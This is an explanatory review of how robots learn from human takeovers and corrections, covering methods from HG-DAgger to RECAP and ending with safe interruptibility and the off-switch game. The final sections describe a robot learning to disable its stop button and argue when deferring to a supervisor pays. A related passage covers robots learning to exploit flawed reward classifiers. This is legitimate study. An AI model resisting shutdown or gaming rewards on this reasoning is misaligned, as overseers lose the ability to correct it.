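Copying the corrections perfectly doesn't solve this. Suppose a hospital cart always turns into a cluttered side corridor, and the supervisor then takes over and steers it out. A cart that keeps making the turn but steers out exactly as she did makes no errors on the recorded examples, so training on them won't correct the turn. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical counterexample of this kind.

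Late takeovers can also distort the safety threshold that HG-DAgger learns. Kelly and colleagues measure how much several versions of the policy disagree at each takeover, and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. In simulation, cars that started where disagreement was below the threshold had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started where it was above. If a supervisor habitually takes over late, the policies probably disagree more by then, which makes the threshold too high.

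### Treating the moments before a takeover as bad

Spencer and colleagues' solution, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses what the robot did before the takeover. They count the robot's actions as good enough while the supervisor lets it carry on, but label the last few steps before she takes over as bad. Her own actions become examples to copy. The software learns to give each action a score, which should be below a set level for good actions and above it for bad ones, and the robot chooses the action with the lowest score.

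In one test, a one-tenth-scale car learned a right turn using either EIL or HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger needed half as much driving as EIL (560 steps compared with 1,120) before the car reliably avoided collisions. However, its final policy steered much less smoothly, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for a human driver. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from abrupt recoveries, while EIL had also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted.

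EIL relies on the supervisor taking over as soon as the robot leaves the acceptable region. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad, about 3 metres of driving. They chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead, and they expected the expert to react in much less time than that.

They also varied the supervisor's tolerance in simulations where a program acted as the supervisor. A supervisor that intervened too readily had to do more work and kept the car from reaching situations it could have learned from, while one that was too passive gave the car too little to learn from.

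### One drift and two supervisors

Zhu and colleagues model late takeovers as the result of a supervisor's tolerance for errors. The supervisor adds up the robot's errors over a window of recent steps and takes over when the total exceeds her intervention threshold. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher threshold, so more errors build up before she takes over. A single very large error can still make her act at once.

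Suppose a cart starts drifting towards a wall at step 3, and the window covers five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Total over the last five steps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Kim is prompt and has a threshold of 5, so she takes over after step 5. Lee is distracted and has a threshold of 18, so she would take over after step 8. With HG-DAgger, Kim's examples start when the error is 3, and Lee's start when it is 6. Neither set of examples shows the cart what to do at step 3, but Kim's starts closer to that step.

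Suppose a designer using EIL labels the last three steps before a takeover as bad. In Kim's run, this correctly labels steps 3 to 5. In Lee's run, it labels steps 6 to 8, so the cart learns that the start of the drift was good driving. A six-step window would fix Lee's run, but it would also label steps 1 and 2 of Kim's run as bad, when nothing was wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps, and neither worked well.

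### Comparing stretches of driving

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), doesn't label each step before a takeover as good or bad. It uses the supervisor's own judgement of how far things had gone when she took over, on a scale of four:

1. The robot had made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown.
2. It had made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
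3. It was in a critical state, and the run would end without immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or she took over too late to save the run.

The label records how serious the situation had become when the supervisor intervened, as a proxy for her threshold for intervening. Seriousness is easier to judge afterwards than how many seconds late she was.

The software then compares two equally long stretches of driving, one that ended in a takeover and one that didn't. It treats the first as having the higher total error if the threshold for that stretch was at least as high as the threshold for the second. Lee's takeover after step 8 shows that the total had exceeded 18. Any stretch that Kim watched without stepping in must have totalled 5 or less, so Lee's stretch was worse.

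The comparison doesn't work in reverse, because an interrupted stretch isn't always worse than one that a supervisor let pass. Kim took over when the total was 6, while Lee let steps 3 to 7 pass with a total of 15. LfDI therefore doesn't use such pairs.

A neural network learns from these comparisons to estimate the cost of each action. The software adds up the estimated costs over each stretch and converts the totals, A and B, into a probability:

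probability that the first stretch was worse = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

If the network gives Lee's stretch a total cost of 1 and Kim's a total cost of 2, the probability of the correct answer is only 27%. Training adjusts the costs to raise that probability. Ordinary driving appears in both kinds of stretch, while drifting appears mostly before takeovers, so over many comparisons the network should learn to assign most of the cost to drifting.

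Comparisons can't determine where zero is on the cost scale, because adding the same amount to the cost of every step leaves every comparison unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a second training signal. They add random noise to the expert's action and train the network to give a cost equal to the size of the noise, so that the expert's own action has a cost of zero. If the expert steered 10 degrees to the left and the noise makes it 13, the cost should be 3.

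Finally, they train the robot's policy to minimise

(cost of the robot's action)² + (difference from the expert's action)² + a penalty for large network weights

The first term applies in every recorded state, and the second applies only where the expert was in control. Training can therefore change what the cart does at step 3, even though no supervisor has shown it the right action there.

### Results in simulated traffic

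Zhu and colleagues had people supervise simulated cars on a highway, at a roundabout and at an intersection. They asked the supervisors to tolerate more errors as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. Supervisors also intervened late without being asked to, when they reacted too slowly or waited to see whether the car would recover.

The table shows the termination rate, which is the share of test runs that ended because the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

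| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| EIL | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

On the highway, cars trained with LfDI also travelled 82% further than those trained with HG-DAgger. Some of this advantage came from extra data, because LfDI also learned from runs that nobody supervised, in which the software labelled every crash as a 4. Without those runs, its termination rate was 0.50, which is fairer to compare with HG-DAgger's 0.85 because HG-DAgger can't learn from a run without a takeover.

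The supervisors' labels mattered as well. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the level of tolerance they had asked for, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. Without the expert actions with added noise, it rose to 0.99, so the comparisons were useless on their own.

The gain at the intersection was small, and LfDI cars completed the turn no more often than HG-DAgger cars (51% against 52%). Other simulated cars sometimes crashed and blocked the junction, which limited what any method could achieve. The highway task also had the most data, with over 2,200 interventions, compared with about 800 at the roundabout and 1,000 at the intersection.

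LfDI cars drove about 5% more slowly on the highway than HG-DAgger cars, but this probably doesn't explain their safety, because cars trained with only the noised expert actions were even slower and had a termination rate of 0.84.

### The effect of delay by itself

The traffic tests compare methods but don't show how much harm the delay did. Zhu and colleagues measured that harm with a simulated humanoid robot. People can't control the robot well enough to correct it, so a fully trained program acted as the supervisor. HG-DAgger then learned from three sets of corrections of equal size.

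| Delay of the corrections | Reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

The paper gives no unit for terminations. The figures are above 1, so they can't be fractions of runs like those in the traffic tests, but they could be percentages or counts. Either way, late corrections led to about three times as many terminations as prompt ones.

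LfDI reduced the figure for high delay to 3.99, about the same as HG-DAgger with average delay. HG-DAgger did better than both when corrections came promptly. If designers can get supervisors to react sooner, that will probably help more than a better way of learning from late corrections.

All of these tests took place in simulators. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the supervisor acts optimally once she is in control. A person who takes over at the last moment may well swerve or brake too hard, and the robot would learn to copy her.

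*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against this assumption. The researchers recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks and measured each action against a fully trained policy. People's corrections were worse than their ordinary demonstrations and didn't consistently bring the robot closer to success.

The same recordings support Zhu and colleagues' idea that errors add up over a window. The quality of the robot's latest action was nearly the same whether or not people took over. People tended to step in after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over several steps.

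### When people correct a better robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervisors tolerate fewer errors as a robot improves, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues assume.

Sixty people each supervised a robot arm as it put 64 shapes into holes of matching colours. Half of them had a competent robot, which would have placed 75% of the shapes correctly without help, and the rest had an incompetent one, which would have placed 25%. The arm moved in one of three ways: directly to its target ("predictable"), with an exaggerated path that showed early which hole it was heading for ("legible"), or towards other holes first ("illegible"). Ten people supervised each of the six combinations of competence and movement. Participants could push the arm at any time, and they believed it was learning from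 them, though it actually followed fixed plans.

People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it for longer. When the motion was legible, people made their first correction with an average of 16% of the path left for the competent robot and 4% for the incompetent one. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. The researchers suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgement of when a correction was needed.

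The timing tests treat 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which the researchers acknowledge may make the results look more certain than they are. The study's error rates have a more serious problem:

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of uncorrected runs that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Share of successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |

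The first two rows can't both be right. The incompetent robot was due to fail in 48 of its 64 runs and succeed in the other 16. If people missed 11.3% of the failures, or about five per person, then about a quarter of the uncorrected runs were failures, not 4.1%. Averaging the rates person by person could lower that share, but not below 8.5%.

The researchers most likely swapped the two rows. Missing 4.1% of 48 failures means about two misses per person, and two failures among 18 uncorrected runs is 11%, which matches the other row. If so, people missed 7.1% of the competent robot's failures and 4.1% of the incompetent robot's. That would reverse the paper's conclusion, but it fits the researchers' original prediction and the research on complacency.

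Or they may have swapped the two robots. People would still have missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, but the timing result would be reversed, so it is uncertain whether people correct a better robot sooner. An hour with a robot that never improves is also a weak test of how trust develops over weeks, as it did for Uber's operators.

*MILE* (2025) presents a model that accounts for both early and late corrections. A supervisor has to decide whether to step in before she sees the robot's next action, so she predicts what it will do and weighs the likely result against the effort of stepping in. She takes over too early if she underestimates the robot and too late if she overestimates it.

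*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) collected 3,585 corrections from 120 people on the same task. Many people waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it. The holes were close together, so it may have been hard to tell sooner which one the arm was heading for, and the delay doesn't necessarily mean people were inattentive.

The researchers tested whether software could use the start of a person's push to work out where she wanted the arm to go. Using the timing of the push improved the estimate for corrections made in the first 90% of the movement, but made it worse when they included last-moment corrections. By then her hand was usually near the right hole, so its position already gave the software most of the information it needed.

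### Taking over too early and letting go too late

An early takeover can also waste the supervisor's time, because much of the recording then shows the robot things it can already do (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *TimelyDAgger*). In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated robot had to open a drawer and pick up an object lying at an unfamiliar angle. A program acting as the expert took over at one of six fixed times, and each version of the robot trained on the same number of expert actions. After training, the robot succeeded in 42% of runs if the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% if it had waited until step 80.

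TimelyDAgger is a robot-gated method that measures how unusual the policy's internal signals are compared with those in successful demonstrations, and requests help when this measure passes a threshold. It lowers the threshold if the expert's first action reverses the robot's last movement, because the request came too late. It raises the threshold if the robot would have done nearly the same as the expert, because the request came too early.

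Zhao and colleagues tested TimelyDAgger with three types of policy in 15 simulated settings, and it led to the highest success rate in 13. The "human-gated" method in the comparison was a program that took over after a preset sign of failure, so these results don't show that a robot times takeovers better than a person. TimelyDAgger also did best when a real robot had to plug in a cable, but the paper reports "selected sequences" of 30 trials per method, so the advantage may look larger than it is.

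Checking for a reversed movement might also help LfDI estimate the supervisor's delay without asking her, which Zhu and colleagues would like to do. But a reversal doesn't always mean that she was late. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. A supervisor who pulls the arm back to try the other side may be interrupting an attempt that would have worked.

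Supervisors can also keep control for too long. In *AutoIntervene* (2026), operators who decided when to switch control sometimes kept it during parts of the task that the robot could already do. The automatic system returned control once both the robot's situation and its intended action resembled the demonstrations. Across seven tasks, automatic switching led to a higher average success rate than manual switching. It also needed about 74% less extra recording time than collecting complete new demonstrations.

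Late or missing interventions may do less harm in reinforcement learning, where the robot also learns from its own failures. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions still significantly affected training. It advises operators to complete the task themselves in the first three to five runs. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, they should let it explore within its safety limits until time runs out, and give another full demonstration only after five failures in a row.

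## Training robots to work faster and better than their supervisors

Even when a supervisor corrects a robot quickly, the correction can be a poor example to learn from. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick or 3D mouse tends to move in short bursts, stop to check the camera image and sometimes overshoot. A robot trained to imitate the correction also learns the pauses.

Suppose a hospital cart's software chooses a movement ten times a second. A bed partly blocks the corridor, leaving a narrow gap on the left and a wide one on the right. The cart tries the narrow gap and gets stuck. Lee, the supervisor, takes over, backs the cart out, stops for three seconds to study the camera image and drives through the wide gap. The software then finishes the delivery. The training method HG-DAgger trains the cart only on Lee's part, so the cart learns to back out of the narrow gap, wait three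 seconds and go right. It doesn't learn to avoid the narrow gap in the first place or to skip the unnecessary wait.

Reinforcement learning can teach the cart to work both faster and better than its supervisor, because it rewards actions based on their results. However, someone has to decide which results earn a reward.

### Stepping in as a signal

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) derive the reward from the supervisor's decision to intervene. They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, as when a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision.

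With RLIF, the robot receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The supervisor may steer for a few steps before she returns control. All the steps, hers and the robot's, go into one dataset together with some earlier demonstrations. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for successive steps. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The best possible total is 0, for a run in which nobody intervenes.

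In Lee's case, the −1 goes to the cart's last step before she took over. Training also lowers the scores of earlier steps that tend to lead there, including the turn to the left. Her three-second wait and her driving both get 0, so the cart isn't specifically trained to copy or avoid the wait.

Luo and colleagues first tested RLIF in simulation, using programs of varying skill as supervisors. A robot hand had to turn a pen, and two legged robots, Walker and Hopper, had to move forward. The pen scores are success rates, and the Walker and Hopper scores are percentages of a reference expert's performance.

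| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | Behaviour cloning, no corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 73 | 54 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 54 | 44 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 12 | 44 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 80 | 65 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 25 | 65 |

With a weak supervisor, robots trained with HG-DAgger did worse than robots trained by behaviour cloning without any corrections, so copying her corrections did harm. Robots trained with RLIF did far better than their weak supervisors.

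But these supervisors were weak only at doing the task. RLIF still needs a supervisor who can tell when the robot is performing badly, even if that supervisor can't do the task well. Each program decided when to step in by using a separate function to score the robot's action against its own. In the main Walker results, that function came from an expert-level program, so the supervisor with a score of 20 walked badly but had an expert's judgement of walking. When the researchers gave it poorer judgement, the robot's score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34. With interventions at random times, the score was 19. The robots also started with 10 to 50 recorded runs from an expert to learn from.

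The paper's mathematical analysis leads to much the same conclusion. Suppose a perfect cart scores 100, Lee's driving scores 60, and a cart that always did what she judges best would score 95. DAgger's guarantee allows the trained cart to fall 40 points short of perfect, while RLIF's allows only 5. Each guarantee also allows for small errors that the supervisor tolerates, and that allowance can be larger for RLIF. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller worst-case shortfall doesn't prove that it does better every time.

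They also tested RLIF on a real arm with a human supervisor, starting from five mediocre demonstrations. After 20 minutes of training, including resets and stops, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test trials. It unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20. These are good results for so little training, though a robot with a true success rate of 86% would succeed 20 times in a row about 5% of the time.

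RLIF's reward doesn't favour speed. A slow run without an intervention scores 0, the same as a fast one. Discounting even favours delay, because with γ at 0.99, an intervention 100 steps away counts as only −0.37. If Lee steps in only to prevent collisions, a cart that stands still in front of the bed gets a perfect score. She can prevent this by also taking over from idle carts. She can't do much about mistakes she doesn't see, so a cart isn't penalised for scraping the wall outside the camera's view.

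### Practice on real arms

Rewarding a robot for finishing the task removes the advantage of standing still. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built HIL-SERL, a system that uses such a reward, and described it in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper with the same lead author.

An operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples of the task, typically 200 finished and 1,000 unfinished. Software uses these to train a classifier that recognises success from camera images. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot arm starts to practise while she corrects it with a 3D mouse.

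The system keeps two stores of data. Demonstrations go into one, the robot's own practice goes into the other, and corrections go into both. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, so the robot's practice doesn't swamp the smaller amount of human data. A network learns to score every action in every situation, with the target

score = reward now + γ × score of the next action

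The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 until then, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in grasping tasks. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

An action that reliably leads to success T steps later scores about γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor, so every pause the robot eliminates raises its score. For inserting a memory card, γ was 0.97 and the robot acted ten times a second, so success after 8.3 seconds scored 0.08 and success after 4.8 seconds scored 0.23.

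If Lee's cart used the same settings, removing her three-second wait would make the route about two and a half times as valuable. The cart could learn this by trying her route without the wait. Her correction is still useful because it shows the cart a way past the bed that the cart might take hours to find by trial and error.

The researchers tested how much human help mattered on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never assembled a car dashboard. With corrections, it did both every time. For the third task, flipping an object in a pan, 200 demonstrations without corrections were enough for a 100% success rate.

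HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials of each task below. The imitation figures come from HG-DAgger, which had the same number of practice runs and a similar number of interventions.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Imitation success rate | Imitation time | HIL-SERL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
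| Push a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Hand an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The paper's average for imitation is 49.7%, but this includes two tasks for which the researchers used plain behaviour cloning because a person can't easily correct the robot midway. One was whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. HG-DAgger averaged 54% on the other ten tasks. A more advanced imitation method, trained on 200 demonstrations, reached only 27% on the memory card task, so an outdated network is unlikely to explain the gap.

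Luo and colleagues call the robot's times superhuman, but the table compares them with the times of robots that copied people. Those robots could not become faster than their examples, so HIL-SERL probably does beat a person who steers the arm with a 3D mouse. That is a low standard for speed, since a person can probably plug in a USB cable by hand in less than 6.7 seconds.

The arm also spent much of its training time not practising. Training the memory-card policy took 90 minutes, but the 32,000 steps it learned from take only 53 minutes at ten steps a second. Resets, planned stops and computation account for much of the rest. The operator intervened often at first and not at all by the end, but she had to be available throughout.

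The researchers also advise supervisors against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the network then overestimates the robot's chance of success. If Lee always frees the cart and completes the delivery, the network can treat being stuck beside the bed as a normal stage of a successful run. Short corrections worked better, with the robot practicing between them.

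### Rating each second of work

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied similar ideas to a much larger policy and to tasks that take minutes. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Their training method, RECAP, starts from a model that has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The researchers train it on demonstrations of one task and then let it work, with experts correcting some of its attempts. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. From these labels, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a very large number for attempts that fail. RECAP uses the predictions to calculate how much each action helped:

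advantage = predicted steps left now − 50 − predicted steps left 50 steps later

The robot runs at 50 commands a second, so one second is 50 steps. If the network predicts that 500 steps remain and, a second later, that 430 remain, the robot has made 70 steps of progress in 50 steps, so the advantage is 20.

RECAP labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on all the data, with these labels as part of its input. When the robot works, its software always supplies the label "positive" to get the better kind of action. The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's recent actions were positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they raised it until only about 10% qualified.

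Corrections are an exception, because RECAP labels them all positive regardless of their advantage. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle things such as overall speed.

If the cart turns left and the predicted steps rise from 400 to 410 over the next second, the advantage is 400 − 50 − 410 = −60, so the turn is labeled negative. Lee's drive round the right side is labeled positive, and so is her three-second wait, though the formula would probably have given the wait a negative label if the cart had paused by itself. The cart may still learn from its own faster attempts to go without stopping, but it has also learned from an example of waiting labeled positive.

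The table compares the final policy with the same model after it had learned only from demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 per round | None | 50% higher after two rounds |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
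| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 per round | 360 per round | Doubled after two rounds |

The failure rate roughly halved for varied laundry and espresso, and success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. Fewer failures can't account for all of the higher throughput. If success rose from 60% to 80%, for example, throughput would rise by only a third, so doubling throughput would also require the robot to make attempts 1.5 times as fast. Throughput on the box task improved less steadily, falling after the first round before it rose.

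Amin and colleagues report the number of attempts rather than the hours of robot time. If no espresso attempt ran past the task's 200-second limit, the 843 attempts took at most 47 hours. HIL-SERL needed far less time, but its movements last only a few seconds.

The clothes-folding result suggests that corrections have a limit. Correcting the robot became hard as its speed approached that of the expert who had supplied the training data, so the researchers used only the robot's own attempts in the rounds that produced the 50% gain. The result also shows the robot catching up with the expert, but not clearly overtaking them.

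For the other tasks, no experiment separates the effect of the corrections from the effect of the practice. A further test, on folding T-shirts, comes close to doing so. After two rounds of training, a robot that had often folded the shirt with the collar facing down folded it correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues credit reinforcement learning without any corrections, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for this test, and it is unclear whether the robot trained on them.

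### People who label, reset and guard

All three systems can produce robots that need less help, but training those robots takes a lot of help. With RLIF, the supervisor is the only source of reward, so when her attention lapses, the system treats whatever the robot does as approved. HIL-SERL uses a classifier so that she doesn't have to judge every attempt, but the classifier can also be wrong. If it mistakes a half-inserted memory card for a finished job, it rewards the robot for stopping there, and the robot will learn to do so. The researchers sometimes collected extra examples to correct such errors.

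RECAP's labels have the same weakness. A robot that folds shirts with the collar down gets full credit if the person rating its work checks only that the shirt is folded. Training will then make it faster at folding shirts the wrong way.

Training also requires resetting the objects after each attempt. HIL-SERL uses programmed movements for some resets and people for others, while RECAP relies on people. Resetting a memory card in a fixture is easy, but a supervisor who has to refill a coffee grinder or crumple a shirt each time can't watch many other robots.

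Robots that learn by exploring also need safeguards. HIL-SERL's arms can try random movements because their controllers limit the force they apply. RECAP's robots explore more cautiously, mostly through chance variation in what the policy already does, and depend partly on people to demonstrate new solutions. A hospital cart would need similar safeguards, because hitting beds while it learns could injure patients.

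The 100% success rates also apply to narrow conditions. The memory card's starting position, for example, varied by 4 centimetres and 6 degrees, and the HIL-SERL researchers didn't test their policies in unstructured surroundings. The arms did recover when someone moved the target or forced a gripper open, a skill that imitation alone often can't teach.

### Evidence from real supervisors in 2026

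The 2026 evidence supports learning from corrections without copying them exactly, but it casts doubt on RLIF's assumption about when people intervene. RLIF's simulated supervisor reacted to a single bad action, while the people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied reacted to stalled progress.

RLIF can handle some of this, because training passes the −1 back to earlier steps. But its results in simulation may not reliably predict how well it would work with people. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by their success with real supervisors, and again by their success with simulated ones. A simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking as real supervisors. One that reacted to single bad actions, as in RLIF's tests, produced a ranking that matched less closely.

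*GAINS* (2026) presents a method for reinforcement learning with human takeovers. It notes that people intervene at different times in similar situations because of reaction delays, fatigue and personal judgement. If Lee rescues the cart at once on Monday but waits ten seconds on Tuesday, the same turn has two different outcomes. The method therefore learns a range of possible outcomes for each action instead of a single average, which makes it less sensitive to her timing.

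People's corrections are often worse than their ordinary demonstrations. This finding supports all three systems' use of reinforcement learning, but it counts against RECAP's rule of treating every correction as positive. Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, gives corrections a bonus that encourages the robot to try similar actions. As interventions become rarer, the bonus has less influence and the task's reward has more.

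Such a bonus could teach the robot to get into trouble. If Lee's help earns extra reward, the cart might learn to turn into the gap to get it. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of scores. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choice of action, while the other counts only the task reward and supplies the estimate of what happens next. The bonus therefore makes the robot more likely to choose Lee's actions, but no more likely to get into situations where it needs her help. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than those of competing methods, in simulation and on real robots.

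## When a robot should follow a supervisor who may be wrong

RLIF and similar training methods treat a takeover as a sign that the robot did something wrong. But a person may stop a robot for a reason unrelated to its work, or by mistake. Several theoretical models cover how a robot's software should respond in these cases. They describe idealised robots and people, so they are most useful for showing which assumptions the right response depends on.

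### How interruptions bias learning

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong described a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring travel time, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot might also learn to disable its stop button, because that too prevents the loss of reward.

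Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data, a seemingly easy solution, changes a robot's behaviour in unfortunate ways, according to an announcement of the research by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If people interrupt a cart mostly when it is about to hit something, for example, deleting those trips removes the evidence that it was driving badly.

Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if, after enough training, it learns the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their scheme in three parts: a signal that starts the interruption, a policy that the robot follows during it, and a probability that the interruption takes effect. This probability rises towards 1 over time but has to stay below 1 during training so that the robot can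 still practise.

Whether a robot meets the definition depends on how its training method scores actions. Two standard methods of reinforcement learning, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

- Q-learning: reward now + γ × score of the best next action
- Sarsa: reward now + γ × score of the next action that the robot actually takes

Suppose that carrying a box scores 1, walking back empty-handed scores 0, and the discount factor γ is 1. On half the trips, a person overrides the robot and makes it walk back. Q-learning still scores going outside at 1, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is carrying a box. Sarsa scores it at 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to sort instead.

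Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible if the robot explores enough, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The changed version calculates its target from the action the robot's own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the person imposed. Both results depend on recording the interruption as a change of action. If the software records that the robot tried to carry a box and got no reward, even Q-learning will lower the score for carrying.

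*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives Q-learning as an example of "ignorance", because a robot trained this way acts as if nobody will ever change what it does. The review lists Orseau and Armstrong's modified algorithms under "indifference", where the designer adjusts the rewards so that the robot has no preference about being interrupted, though it notes that the two approaches are equivalent in a certain sense. If the rain continues after training, the Q-learning robot keeps going outside for an average reward of 0.5 when it could get 0.6 by sorting. Ignorance also discards information when the interruption was a response to a mistake, as when Lee took over the cart in the narrow gap. Safe interruptibility therefore suits interruptions that will stop after training, or robots that could do serious harm by avoiding interruption.

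In a fleet, interrupting one robot can change what the others learn. If a supervisor always stops cart A when it meets cart B in a corridor, cart B may learn that it never has to give way.

### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible robot doesn't learn to avoid its off switch, but it gains nothing from having one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot does better by leaving the switch working.

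Their robot tries to maximise what an action is worth to a person, U, without knowing U exactly. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0. The benefit of waiting is

average of (U × probability that she allows the action) − the larger of (average U) and 0

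If the supervisor always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting for her decision is never worse than the robot's own best choice. Waiting is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad, because the robot learns from her decision which it is. If she presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is never better than its own best choice.

Suppose the hospital cart could squeeze past a bed. With a probability of 0.6 this is worth +10, and otherwise it is worth −10 because the cart knocks over a drip stand. Acting alone yields an average of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a perfect supervisor yields 6, because she allows only the good attempts. If she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

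6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If waiting subtracts 1 from it, e has to be below 0.3, so a supervisor who is wrong a quarter of the time is still worth waiting for.

The same calculation gives different limits for other carts:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting alone | Deferring pays if e is below | With a waiting cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
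| 0.6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.10 | never pays |
| 0.95, but a bad action costs 100 | 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

If a good action helps as much as a bad one hurts, and waiting does no harm, deferring helps only when the supervisor is wrong less often than the robot would be. The more accurate the robot is, the more accurate the supervisor must be for deferring to help. This is one argument for Waymo's decision to have its cars request fewer confirmations. The last row shows why this argument fails when a rare mistake is very harmful.

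A single error rate also doesn't distinguish needless vetoes from missed failures. In the first example, a supervisor who vetoes 40% of good actions but catches every bad one reduces the value of deferring from 6 to 3.6. One who misses 40% of bad actions but never vetoes a good one reduces it only to 4.4. Missed failures would matter more if the cart were less reliable.

### How people err and how certain the robot is

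Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible person as someone who errs mostly when little is at stake:

probability that she allows the action = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))

A higher β means a less rational person. At β = 5, the person is wrong about 12% of actions worth +10 or −10, and about 45% of those worth +1 or −1. These estimates are too optimistic for someone who has stopped paying attention. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, so the danger to Herzberg couldn't make the operator decide more carefully.

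One example of a bad supervisor is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. The software already has a good estimate of what it should do, and a toddler pressing an off switch gives almost no information about how well the car is driving, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

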